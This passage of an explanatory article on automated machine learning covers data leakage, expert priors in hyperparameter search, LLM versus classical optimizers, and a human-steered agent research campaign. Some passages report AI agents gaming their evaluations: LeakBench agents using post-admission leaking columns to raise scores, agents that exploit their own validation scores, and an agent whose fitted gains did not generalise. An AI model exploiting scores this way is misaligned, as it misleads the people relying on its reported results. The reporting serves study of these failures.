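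Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than the sticker example suggests, to include failing to keep training and test data apart, using features that a model should not have, and testing on data that don't represent the cases of interest. One study of high blood pressure made the second mistake by using the patient's blood pressure medicine as a feature. Kapoor and Narayanan did not divide this second type any further, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires domain knowledge and depends on the problem.

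Leakage can also mislead researchers across a field. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed political science papers claiming that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple and much older method. They found leakage in every one of these papers. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

Software can prevent some of these errors without knowing what the columns mean. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured how much five common mistakes inflate the AUROC, using eight mostly small datasets. One mistake is including test data in target encoding, which replaces each category with its average outcome. For example, if the shop replaces each supplier's name with the average sales of that supplier's products and includes the test days in the average, the feature contains part of the answer. In the study, this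 mistake raised the AUROC by an average of 2.42 percentage points, even though the category was pure noise. Using the test data to choose features added 1.93 points, and letting copies of test cases into the training data added 1.52. Rescaling the columns or filling in missing values before splitting the data made almost no difference.

Target encoding does more damage when categories are small, because each outcome then influences its own category's average more. In Sharma's tests, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two cases per category and 0.61 with fifty. To keep copies of test cases out of the training data, a tool has to remove duplicate rows before it splits the data, or keep all copies on the same side of the split. It can avoid the other four mistakes by splitting first and calculating everything else from the training part only. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth,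 2026) describes software that enforces this order. It trains models only on data it has split itself, and it allows only one final test on the held-back data. But as Roth points out, such software cannot detect that a column contains the outcome under another name. It would not catch the stickers, because their column is in the table before the split and looks like any other.

### Whether agents notice

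An agent can read column names and documentation, so it could in principle ask when staff print the stickers. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid this kind of leakage. The agents were given a made-up table of hospital admissions and had to build a model to predict deaths in hospital. Three of the available columns contained information from after admission, such as the length of the stay. One version of the instructions was only to get the highest possible AUROC. The other added that the prediction was for the moment of admission and that later information was off limits.

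| Model behind the agent | Runs with leakage, score only | Runs with leakage, prediction time stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2026) | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 (August 2026) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Fable 5.1, tested only in a chat, avoided the leaking columns under both sets of instructions. For the two newer models in the table, adding one sentence about the prediction time stopped the leakage. However, ten runs without leakage are still compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. Bao and colleagues no longer have complete logs of the August runs, so those results are less certain.

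Nobody had told the agents when the prediction was due, so it would be a little unfair to blame the results in the first column on a lack of intelligence. A simple program that keeps adding whichever column raises the score the most made the same mistake in every run. Leaking columns raise the score, so any tool that follows the score alone, including classical AutoML, will tend to choose them.

Users also can't rely on a suspiciously high score to reveal leakage. On real records from MIMIC-IV, leakage raised the AUROC by only 0.07, but it raised another measure, which is more sensitive to how many of the patients flagged as high-risk die, by 0.38.

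A list of forbidden column names is a fragile defence against leaks. In tests by Bao and colleagues, the list caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none once they gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for the length of the stay. A check based on when the information in each column becomes available caught it every time. That check also caught a leaking column that they had combined with others into a risk score, because it traced the score back to its sources.

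That check depends on people entering accurate times, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that clinical experts have not independently confirmed theirs. For the Chinese hospital records in their study, they treat diagnoses flagged as present on admission as available at admission. Ramadan and colleagues warn about this kind of flag in US data, where it is added after the stay. If the Chinese hospitals also add it after the stay, some of the models meant to be free of leakage still have it. Finding out when the flags are added would require asking the staff who enter them.

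Agents can also introduce leakage through their own calculations. In an experiment in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), an agent wrote database queries to create new features. Two of these were meant to summarise the past week, but for a midweek prediction they could include outcomes from later that week. The researchers found the error by reading the agent's work and asking it to check itself, and they removed both features. The shop would have the same problem if Wednesday's forecast used the sales total for the whole week.

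### Asking what is missing and recording when things are known

These findings suggest that people who know the data can help by saying what the table omits and establishing when each field becomes known.

A manager will probably give a short answer to a general question such as "Is anything missing?", but can more easily remember details about particular days. The tool could show the manager a mix of twenty days when the forecast was badly wrong and twenty when it was about right, without saying which are which, and ask what was unusual about each. If the manager mentions delivery problems equally often for good and bad forecasts, they probably aren't the cause of the errors. The tool should also ask which other records exist, including photographs, notes and messages from suppliers, because an agent may never find a folder it can't access.

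A small trial can show whether a missing fact is worth collecting. In the roof example, an employee could grade the roofs in 100 photographs, which might take an hour. About 20 would be bad. If the model trained on the table alone had predicted much too little for most of those 20 houses, the insurer would have good reason to use software to grade the roofs in all the photographs. The shop could run a similar trial with a few weeks of notes about the melons. Once the new column is in the table, the shop can repeat the swap test to see whether the manager still knows something the table leaves out.

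The tool should record where each feature came from. In You, Li and colleagues' *KnowFeat* (2026), an agent builds features from written domain knowledge, such as rules and expert opinions, and each feature it keeps has a record of the knowledge behind it. With such a record, the shop would know to remove the payday column if the factory closed.

For the timing, Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction first and then establishing with experts whether each variable is really known by then. They also advise researchers to publish a short statement of these assumptions. The shop could keep a simple list. If it stays open until nine, an hour after placing its order, the list might look like this:

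| Field | When it becomes known | Can tomorrow's forecast use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast for tomorrow | 5 pm today | Yes |
| Tomorrow's measured temperature | Tomorrow night | No |
| Today's sales | 9 pm today | Only the sales up to 8 pm |
| Today's sales after refunds | In three days | No |
| Tomorrow's reduced-price stickers | Tomorrow afternoon | No |

The sales rows are the easiest to get wrong. The shop uses today's sales in its forecast, so the training table must contain each day's sales up to eight o'clock, before any refunds, but many systems keep only the final figure. The list should therefore give the time each value entered the system, which can be later than the event it describes.

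When software combines several fields into a new feature, that feature becomes known only when the last of its sources does:

$$t_{\text{known}}(\text{feature}) = \max_j \, t_{\text{known}}(\text{source}_j) \le t_{\text{prediction}}$$

A tool can apply this rule automatically to everything an agent builds, as long as the tool can trace the sources. If it can't, it is safest to reject the feature until somebody has documented it, as Bao and colleagues' check does. A false entry in the list will still get through.

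Filling in the list for a table with hundreds of columns would be tedious, so an agent could draft it from the documentation and the database's logs and leave the doubtful entries for the staff. The shop can then test the list by saving a copy of its data at eight o'clock on a few evenings. If a field is blank in the copy but has a value in the training table for the same forecast, the model has been learning from something the shop did not know when it placed the order.

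## Bringing expert knowledge into the search for a model

Even when the table contains everything it should, the model still needs suitable settings. Software can search for these by itself, but people who know roughly where to look can shorten the search. The shop's manager probably has no opinion on how deep the trees in a random forest should be, but may well have a view on how many weeks of past sales the model should learn from. If a block of flats opened across the street five months ago, the last 20 weeks could be a better guide to demand than the last two years.

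This belief becomes an expert prior once the manager expresses it as a probability distribution, for example that the best value is probably near 20 weeks but could be anywhere from 4 to 104. How useful the prior is depends on how long each trial takes. If the shop can train and test a model in ten seconds, it can try every whole number of weeks in that range in about 17 minutes, so the prior adds little. It matters more for a large neural network, which can take days to train. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of papers from two machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, in which researchers typically trained fewer than 50 full models per experiment. Tuning by hand was the most common method, and Bayesian optimization, the standard automated alternative, accounted for less than 7% of tuning efforts. Hvarfner and colleagues think researchers rarely used Bayesian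 optimization partly because it had no good way to use what they already knew.

### How Bayesian optimization picks the next trial

Auto-WEKA used Bayesian optimization to search through algorithms and their hyperparameters. After each trial, this method updates a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the error for any setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function then scores the untested settings by how useful they would be to try, and the search runs the one with the highest score.

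Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe the acquisition function as a balance between exploitation, which means testing where the surrogate predicts success, and exploration, which means testing where it has little data. The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. If $f^*$ is the lowest error so far, and the surrogate predicts an error of $m$ with a standard deviation of $s$, then

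$$\text{EI}(x) = (f^*-m)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z=\frac{f^*-m}{s}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$.

Suppose the shop has tried 4, 26 and 104 weeks of history, and the forecasts missed by an average of 6.0, 5.2 and 5.9 loaves. For 20 weeks, which is close to the 26 already tested, the surrogate predicts an error of 5.1 loaves, give or take 0.1. For 60 weeks it predicts 5.3, give or take 0.4. The expected improvement is 0.108 loaves for 20 weeks and 0.115 for 60. The search therefore tries 60 weeks next, even though the predicted error is higher, because the greater uncertainty makes a large improvement more likely.

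### Multiplying the score by a belief

πBO brings the manager's belief into the choice of the next trial. The user supplies a distribution $\pi(x)$ for where the best setting lies, and the software multiplies the acquisition function $a(x)$ by it:

$$a(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

$n$ is the number of the current trial, and $\beta$ represents the user's confidence in the belief. Hvarfner and colleagues set $\beta$ to a tenth of the planned number of trials, so $\beta$ is 10 for a search of 100 trials.

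If the manager thinks 20 weeks is four times as likely as 60 to be the best value, then at trial 10, where the exponent is 1, 20 weeks gets a factor of 4 relative to 60. Its score is then 0.43 against 0.115, and the search tries 20 weeks first. The factor is 16 at trial 5 and 2 at trial 20. By trial 100 it is $4^{0.1}$, or about 1.15, so the belief affects the choice only when the scores are otherwise nearly tied. The decay makes sense because the surrogate improves with every trial, while the manager's belief stays the same.

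A wrong belief slows the search. Suppose 60 weeks is the best value, and its expected improvement is three times that of 20 weeks. If nothing else changed, the search would favour 20 weeks up to trial 12 and switch at trial 13, when the factor falls below 3. In practice it would usually switch sooner, because each trial near 20 weeks reduces the uncertainty there, which lowers the expected improvement of another trial there.

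The search can always recover in this way as long as the manager gives every setting some probability. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the search would never try a setting with no probability. Some of the AutoML users interviewed around 2020 narrowed the permitted range, which has the same effect on the settings they excluded. Narrowing the range saves more time than a prior if the person is right, but the search can't correct a mistake.

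Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the worst-case loss with a prior is at most

$$\left(\frac{\max \pi}{\min \pi}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

times the loss of ordinary expected improvement. This factor approaches 1 as the search goes on, so in the long run a bad prior makes no difference. The long run can be far off, though. If someone thinks the best-looking setting is a million times likelier than the worst-looking one, the factor is still about 4 at trial 100 with $\beta = 10$, and it takes 1,000 trials to get down to 1.15. A confident expert who is wrong can therefore waste most of a small budget despite the guarantee.

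In tests with deliberately good priors, πBO stayed up to ten times closer to the best possible score than ordinary Bayesian optimization that began at the prior's best guess. With a narrow prior placed in the worst region, πBO roughly caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimization within 100 trials. On an image-recognition task, πBO had a better result after 4 trials than ordinary Bayesian optimization had after 50, a speed-up of 12.5 times. On a second task, outlining nerve cells in microscope images, the speed-up was 2.5 times.

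For these last two tasks, the researchers centred the priors on the published default settings, which the original software's developers had found by earlier tuning. These priors are a fair imitation of what a practitioner might believe. In most of the other tests, and in much of the later research, the good and bad priors come from the benchmark itself. Researchers evaluate thousands of settings in advance, then build the "expert" belief around one of the best and the misleading belief around one of the worst. Such experiments measure how much a correct belief helps, but not how often real experts have one.

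### Combining beliefs with short training runs

A search can also save computing time by stopping weaker trials early. In successive halving, for example, it might train a neural network with 27 different settings for 3 passes through the data, then train the best 9 for 9 passes, the best 3 for 27, and only the best one for the full 81 (this example keeps a third each time instead of half). Short runs can rank settings wrongly, because some start slowly and finish well. HyperBand therefore repeats the process with longer and longer first rounds.

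HyperBand normally picks its candidates at random. *PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) also draws some from the expert's prior. In the tournament with the shortest first round, half of the candidates are random at the start. When the first round is a full training run, only one in 28 is random, because a bad guess would waste that whole run. Once the search has some results, PriorBand also tries small variations on the best setting so far. It divides trials between the expert's region and the region around that setting based on which better matches the most successful settings. If good results keep appearing far from where the expert expected, the expert's share shrinks, no matter how many trials have run.

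On 12 benchmarks, PriorBand with a good prior was at least as good as HyperBand throughout the search. With a bad prior, centred on the worst of 50,000 random settings, it recovered to HyperBand's level within a budget of about 12 full training runs. A simpler mixture, which always drew half of the candidates at random and half from the prior, was fairly safe but never matched the better option. Mallik and colleagues acknowledge that even 10 to 12 full runs may be too many for some projects. With a smaller budget, a search that starts from a bad prior could end before it recovers.

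Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, go further and prove that a misleading prior cannot make their version of successive halving worse than the version without one. Users state how well they expect each candidate to perform, and the search stops early if these beliefs and the results together provide enough evidence for a winner. Otherwise, it uses its full budget. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the budget in small experiments. The proof assumes that the software can predict a model's final performance fairly accurately from its early training, which is harder for settings that start slowly.

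### Changing your mind during the search

The manager may learn something useful only halfway through the search. After seeing 50 results, for example, they may notice that the good ones all use less than half a year of history. With πBO, they would have to restart the search to add this knowledge.

Seng, Ventola and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Optimization via Interacting with Probabilistic Circuits*, let users add beliefs at any time and criticise how πBO uses them. πBO multiplies the belief by an acquisition function whose shape the user can't see, so the next trial may land far from the region the user favoured. In one simple example, the user's belief was centred on 0.3, but πBO picked its next setting from outside that region.

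They replaced the surrogate with a probabilistic circuit, a model of how all the settings and the score vary together. If the user says the history should be about 20 weeks, the software fixes that value and samples the other settings from those the circuit associates with the best score so far. The software uses the user's belief with a probability that shrinks at every trial. If that probability starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time, it is about 12% after 20 trials.

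With helpful beliefs about only a few settings, this method reached its usual best result 2 to 10 times faster, depending on the task (medians over 500 runs). When beliefs about many settings were misleading, it mostly caught up with standard methods in searches of 2,000 trials, but few people training large models could run that many.

Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025) introduced DynaBO in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*. It keeps πBO's multiplication but weakens each belief according to that belief's own age. If the manager's first belief arrives at trial 50, its exponent at trial 60 is $\beta/10$ rather than $\beta/60$, so with $\beta = 10$ a fourfold preference still counts fourfold. Several beliefs can be active at once, and the software adds their weights together.

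DynaBO also checks each new belief before using it. It draws settings from the belief and from around the best setting found so far, and the surrogate estimates how well each could plausibly perform. If the belief's settings look worse by more than a fixed margin, DynaBO rejects the belief. The check and the other additions took about 12 seconds in an optimization run of roughly 26 hours.

In most tests with helpful beliefs, DynaBO found better settings than πBO, which could use only the first belief. With deceptive beliefs, the check helped in every scenario except a language-modelling task, where it often failed to detect them. The check also rejected good advice too readily on two tasks, so πBO was ahead until the second belief arrived. This is hard to avoid because the check relies on a surrogate fitted only to the trials so far, and an expert's advice is most useful when those trials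 are misleading. Fehring and colleagues therefore suggest showing the user a warning that they can override.

The two groups disagree about probabilistic circuits. In Seng and colleagues' experiments, circuits with helpful beliefs beat πBO and PriorBand on four of five tasks. In Fehring and colleagues' tests, circuits beat ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses no beliefs, only when the user supplied exact values instead of a distribution. Fehring and colleagues had to adapt Seng and colleagues' code for this comparison and discussed the changes with them. Each group chose its own benchmarks and found its own method best, so it is too early to say which is better. Both found that good beliefs usually speed up the search and that bad ones slow it down for a while.

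### Beliefs in plain language

Few shop managers could write down a probability distribution over the weeks of history. *HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) presents a method, HapBO, that lets them write a sentence instead. A language model translates the expert's words into a structured document with a fixed vocabulary. The document can state, for instance, that the score peaks around a certain value, that two settings interact or that the search should avoid a region. An ordinary program then converts it into a belief $\pi(x)$ between 0 and 1 and a trust level $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The language model is not used after this first step, so the expert can read the document and correct any misunderstanding before the search starts.

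HapBO multiplies the acquisition function by

$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x)$$

If the trust level is 0.6, a setting with $\pi = 1$ keeps its full score and one with $\pi = 0$ keeps 40% of it. This weight never fades, but even at the highest trust level it leaves the least favoured setting with a tenth of its score. A wrong belief is therefore a limited handicap throughout the search. In πBO, the handicap can be huge at first, but it shrinks as the weight fades.

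On 40 tuning tasks, Giroux and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the best error found and the lowest possible. It averaged 0.0026 for HapBO and 0.0092 for ordinary Bayesian optimization. The benefit depended heavily on the type of model:

| Type of model | Regret with HapBO | Regret with ordinary Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
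| Support vector machine | 0.0021 | 0.0059 |
| Neural network | 0.0052 | 0.0119 |
| Random forest | 0.0015 | 0.0243 |

About two thirds of the average improvement came from random forests, and two of the five model types did not improve at all. When given deliberately hostile descriptions, HapBO started badly but then recovered better than all but one of the other methods that use language models. Giroux and colleagues note that, with such descriptions, HapBO can still do worse than ordinary Bayesian optimization when the budget is small.

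### Whether the expert has to be human

An open-weight language model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than a person, wrote the beliefs for those 40 tasks from a short description of each task. When asked to guess good settings without any trials, language models achieved 48% to 68% of the possible improvement. This isn't surprising, because people have published a great deal about tuning common types of model.

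Giroux and colleagues also tried a problem about which much less has been written. They used recordings from six rats to search for the spot on the motor cortex where electrical stimulation produces the strongest response in a given leg muscle. The spots the language model guessed were worse than the average spot, and the information it supplied did not improve the search. After an expert added one informative sentence, HapBO matched the final result of ordinary Bayesian optimization in less than half as many trials.

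This is some of the most direct evidence that human knowledge can help a search, since the belief did not come from the benchmark's answers. But it concerns one sentence about one kind of experiment. HapBO also gives more weight to an expert's statements than to a language model's, so the two conditions differed in more than that sentence.

Even where language models do well at tuning, they may add little beyond a good starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared a language model with classical search on tabular data, giving both the same number of trials. The language model had good settings early only because it started from a good default configuration. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points to the validation score and made no measurable difference on new data. Classical search from the same default caught up within a few trials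 and then overtook it. HapBO and ordinary Bayesian optimization both started from a random setting, so a good default alone might have provided some of HapBO's advantage.

### The autoresearch comparison

The best-known test of language models against classical search uses autoresearch, a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes and builds on the best version so far. Ferreira and colleagues tested this agent and eight other methods in their 24-hour comparison, with three random seeds per method.

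The other methods chose values for 14 hyperparameters. Three of them were classical optimizers. TPE and SMAC are forms of Bayesian optimization with different surrogates. CMA-ES instead draws settings from a bell-shaped cloud and moves and reshapes the cloud towards the better results. Random search served as a baseline. LLAMBO, which the researchers tested in two versions, uses a language model as the surrogate. Centaur is the hybrid that lets a language model override CMA-ES on 30% of the trials. All the language-model methods in this table used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. The score is bits per byte, so lower is better:

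| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation between runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, public software version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
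| Agent choosing 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

All three classical optimizers beat all four methods that relied on a language model alone. Among the language-model methods, both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, even though the original version was shown which earlier settings had crashed. The agent that chose 14 settings almost never crashed, but it made such small changes that it barely improved on the default configuration's score of about 0.991.

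With Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent matched TPE, and Centaur improved to 0.9739. Centaur's lead of 0.0029 over TPE is about a sixth of its improvement on the default. With only three runs each, and standard deviations of 0.0012 for Centaur and 0.0019 for TPE, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.001 to 0.007. Centaur is probably better on this task, but the experiment is too small to be sure. CMA-ES, which uses no language model, reached 0.9741 in the best of its three runs and 0.9829 in the worst.

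One of Centaur's overrides shows what a language model can contribute. CMA-ES had proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also switched to an attention pattern that needs less memory (attention is how the network relates words to one another). These changes draw on knowledge that any engineer who trains such networks would have, but that CMA-ES could not have worked out from the scores alone. They produced the best score of the run up to that point.

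In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model proposed 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its trials were slightly less productive than those of CMA-ES. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the average score was 0.9902, hardly better than the default. A model with 0.8 billion parameters that made 10% of the proposals reached 0.9744, close to the result with Opus. That figure comes from two runs and is the best result among the several shares the researchers tried, so luck may have helped. Still, a little general knowledge about training may be enough, and a larger model may not be necessary.

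The comparison covers a single task, and the 24 hours exclude the time the language models spent thinking. Its strongest models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. A broader test from July 2026, *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), has similar results so far. It ran 12 agents and several conventional methods on 30 machine-learning tasks. The agents could use results to improve their settings, but they were weak at refining them over many rounds and at diagnosing problems from complicated logs. Classical optimizers are good at keeping track of results over many rounds, so *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) proposes the reverse of Centaur, with an agent in charge and a surrogate that can inform each of its decisions.

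People influenced all nine autoresearch methods before the search began. They set the permitted range for each of the 14 hyperparameters, and every search started from Karpathy's own configuration. Nobody has tested how well an experienced engineer would do in place of Centaur's language model.

### What to ask the manager

For most hyperparameters, the shop doesn't need a human expert. A tool can start from published defaults, let a language model suggest a prior and leave the rest to a classical optimizer. It should ask the manager only about settings whose best value depends on the shop, such as how many weeks of history to use, how quickly to reduce the weight of old sales, or which products should share a model.

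The manager could answer by naming a value and a range, chosen so that they would be surprised if the best setting fell outside it. The tool can turn this into a distribution that gives every permitted value some probability, and show how many trials the belief is likely to influence. It can also reserve a few trials for a search that ignores the belief. If these find better settings far from the manager's range, the tool should tell the manager while there is still budget to change the search.

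The manager's belief affects only which models the search tries first, because the final choice still depends on the validation score. If the shop tests its models on months before the flats opened, a long enough search may settle on two years of history, even if the manager is sure that 20 weeks is right.

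## Steering an automated search when the score misleads

A validation score can mislead even when the models are tested on the right months. Part of the winning model's score may be due to luck, and models with equal scores may behave very differently when conditions change. A search guided only by the score will not detect either problem.

### The luckiest of many candidates

Suppose the shop tests 16 models on two months of sales, and each would miss by an average of 5 loaves in the long run. Two months is a short test, so luck moves each model's measured error up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.2 loaves. On average, the model with the best score will appear to miss by only 4.65 loaves, but it will still miss by an average of 5 once the shop starts using it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

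Usually some models really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real:

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the models' true errors, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the luck that differs from model to model. If $s$ is 0.1 loaves and $e$ is 0.2, only a fifth of the lead is real. The best of 16 models will then look about 0.40 loaves better than the average one but be only 0.08 better. The shop should still choose it, but shouldn't expect the other 0.32 loaves of improvement.

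Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions and kept the best if it scored higher than the current one. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the selection. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

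Stricter rules for accepting a change, such as requiring the higher-scoring version to score higher again on a second set of questions, did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher the first time. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias in the reported improvement on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

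In the worst case, none of the apparent progress is real. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent could check its methods against six models, and over 34 attempts it cut the average error for these models from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

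Six models are very few to learn from, and the problem is often much smaller in ordinary AutoML. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured how much accuracy appears to improve when someone chooses a model by its test score instead of its validation score. Across 58 datasets, the apparent gain averaged 0.11 percentage points with 2 candidates and 0.27 with 80. The shop has plenty of data from its 500 products, but less than it seems, because a rainy day affects most of them at once.

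Misleading scores are a bigger problem for AI agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by its test score would have raised agents' share of medals in machine-learning competitions by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real competitor could choose this way, but the gap shows how often the agents had a better entry and failed to pick it. The paper attributes the gap to repeated use of the same validation data and to agents that exploit or miscalculate their own scores.

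In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), validation scores predicted test results with only 72.2% accuracy. People's intuition isn't necessarily a better guide. In the one competition where the paper compares people's judgement with a language model's, the people preferred a complex neural network, while the language model correctly favoured a simpler method that was less likely to overfit.

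### Equal scores and different behaviour

A longer test reduces the role of luck, but it may not help when two explanations fit the records equally well. Suppose the shop sells a lot of ice cream in the summer holidays, and its records contain no hot school days. One model may base its forecasts on the heat and another on the holidays. Both can have the same validation score, but on the first hot day of term, the first forecasts 80 ice creams and the second 30.

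D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data of the same kind. In one example, they trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers that set the starting point for the last stage of training.

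The ten models performed about equally well on the standard test images. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of these images probably doesn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also checked how closely the risks predicted by two of the models matched how often patients had the disease. The match was similar for both models with the familiar cameras but clearly different with the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test to choose which model to buy.

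To solve this, somebody has to think of the new camera and test the models on its photographs, since more photographs from the old cameras would not have helped. The shop's manager could likewise point out that the records contain no hot school days. Some AgentDS teams did something similar when they checked for differences between the training and test data instead of trusting their validation scores. If the shop has no such days to test on, the tool can show the manager each model's forecast for an imaginary hot school day and ask which is more plausible.

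### A month with two official results a day

In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how they used AI agents to compete in the Virtual Cell Challenge in autumn 2026. They had to run their search for a month with very few chances to check its true score. Competitors had to predict how human cells respond when researchers reduce the activity of a particular gene. They had to do this for 300 genes, in cell lines (types of cell) for which the organisers released only untreated examples.

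The official score is the average of six metrics. An entry scores 0 for always predicting the average response and 1 for matching a repeat of the real experiment. Each team could get only two official results a day. At the end, the organisers scored each team's final entry once on three new cell lines.

Several agents, mostly running DeepSeek models, proposed and tested changes in parallel. Another agent, running Claude Opus 5, supervised them and talked with a human researcher. Over 34 days, the system ran 4,550 experiments but used only 47 official evaluations, at an estimated total cost of $7,703. It based almost all of its decisions on a local substitute for the official score, which it calculated by leaving some public cell lines out of the training data, predicting their responses and scoring the predictions with the same six metrics.

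The first version of the substitute was badly misleading. It gave 0.33 to an entry that scored 0.10 officially, partly because the cell lines it used for testing were too similar to those in the training data. The system built new versions as official results came in:

| Test data for the local score | In use from | Correlation with official score |
|---|---|---|
| Two cell lines similar to the training data | Day 0 | 0.24 |
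| A stem cell line unlike the training data | Day 2 | 0.79 |
| The same stem cell line, with less detailed measurements | Day 17 | 0.88 |
| Nine cell lines, each left out in turn (an extra check) | Day 28 | 0.76 |

The third version came from investigating why one change had raised the official score by 0.0115 but lowered the local score by 0.010. The supervising agent found that the stem cells had been measured in more detail than the challenge's cells, with about 54,000 molecules counted per cell instead of 20,000. It randomly discarded stem-cell counts until the counts per cell matched, and the local score then ranked four earlier entries in their official order.

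The correlation of 0.88 overstates reliability for everyday decisions because it covers entries from the whole month, and telling a poor early entry from a good late one is easier than choosing between two similar ones. For individual changes, the first version got the direction right in 2 of 6 cases and the last in 7 of 10. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

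The winner's curse also appeared after about 100 variants had been compared on the same test data. Local gains of around 0.003 no longer carried over to the official score. For example, one change that gained 0.0029 locally lost 0.0002 officially.

The team's official score rose from 0.1041 for its first entry to 0.2342 for its last, which ranked 123rd of 1,458. On the three new cell lines, the final entry scored 0.2199 and ranked 102nd of 807. The drop of 0.014 was close to the median of 0.012 among teams that had scored at least 0.2, so the team doesn't seem to have overfitted the official score more than its strongest rivals. But the winner of the final test scored 0.4399, twice the team's score.

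### What the researcher contributed

The researcher typed 302 messages to the supervising agent. Of these, 178 steered the campaign, and they had a median length of 10 words. They included 34 requests for a status update, 21 go-aheads, 32 decisions about submissions, 20 corrections or rules, 29 suggestions for research and 42 changes to the software that ran the search. These are some of the interventions that Wang and colleagues consider the most important:

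| Day | Message, in brief | What followed | Change in official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One metric is always zero | The search began to track the error behind it | +0.0448 |
| 12 | No gain for two days, so search more widely | The supervising agent read the official scoring code | +0.0191 |
| 22 | Look for genuinely new ideas | Most failed, but one helped | +0.0048 |
| 26 | The agents may add new data | They added six datasets | +0.0082 |
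| 28 | Try a particular published method | It passed the local tests but failed officially | −0.0054 |

The metric that was always zero measures the error in the predicted responses, including their size, and gives no credit until the error falls below a threshold. In one run, all 108 complete results scored zero, so the scores did not show whether a change had made the predicted sizes better or worse. The shop would have the same problem if it gave a model one point for each product forecast to within 10%. Cutting the error for strawberries from 40% to 20% would add no points, so the score would give the search no basis for keeping the improvement.

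After the researcher pointed this out, the system added the raw error as a separate goal. It took four messages from the researcher in all before an entry earned any credit on this metric. That entry, on day 8, used a new model of response size, but its overall score was worse than the best so far. The next day, the search combined the new model with other improvements and made the largest gain of the campaign.

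Only part of the gain can be credited to the remark. In Wang and colleagues' full list of results, the metric rose from 0 to 0.113 in that step. It counts for a sixth of the score, so it contributed about 0.019 of the 0.0448 gain. Better predictions of which response belongs to which gene contributed a similar amount. But the metric kept rising after that step, and by the end it accounted for more than a third of the campaign's total improvement.

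The suggestion on day 28 failed, but on day 6 the researcher had suggested trying a generative model, and one became part of every later best entry. With one success and one failure among the main technical suggestions, we can't say much about whether people should propose methods.

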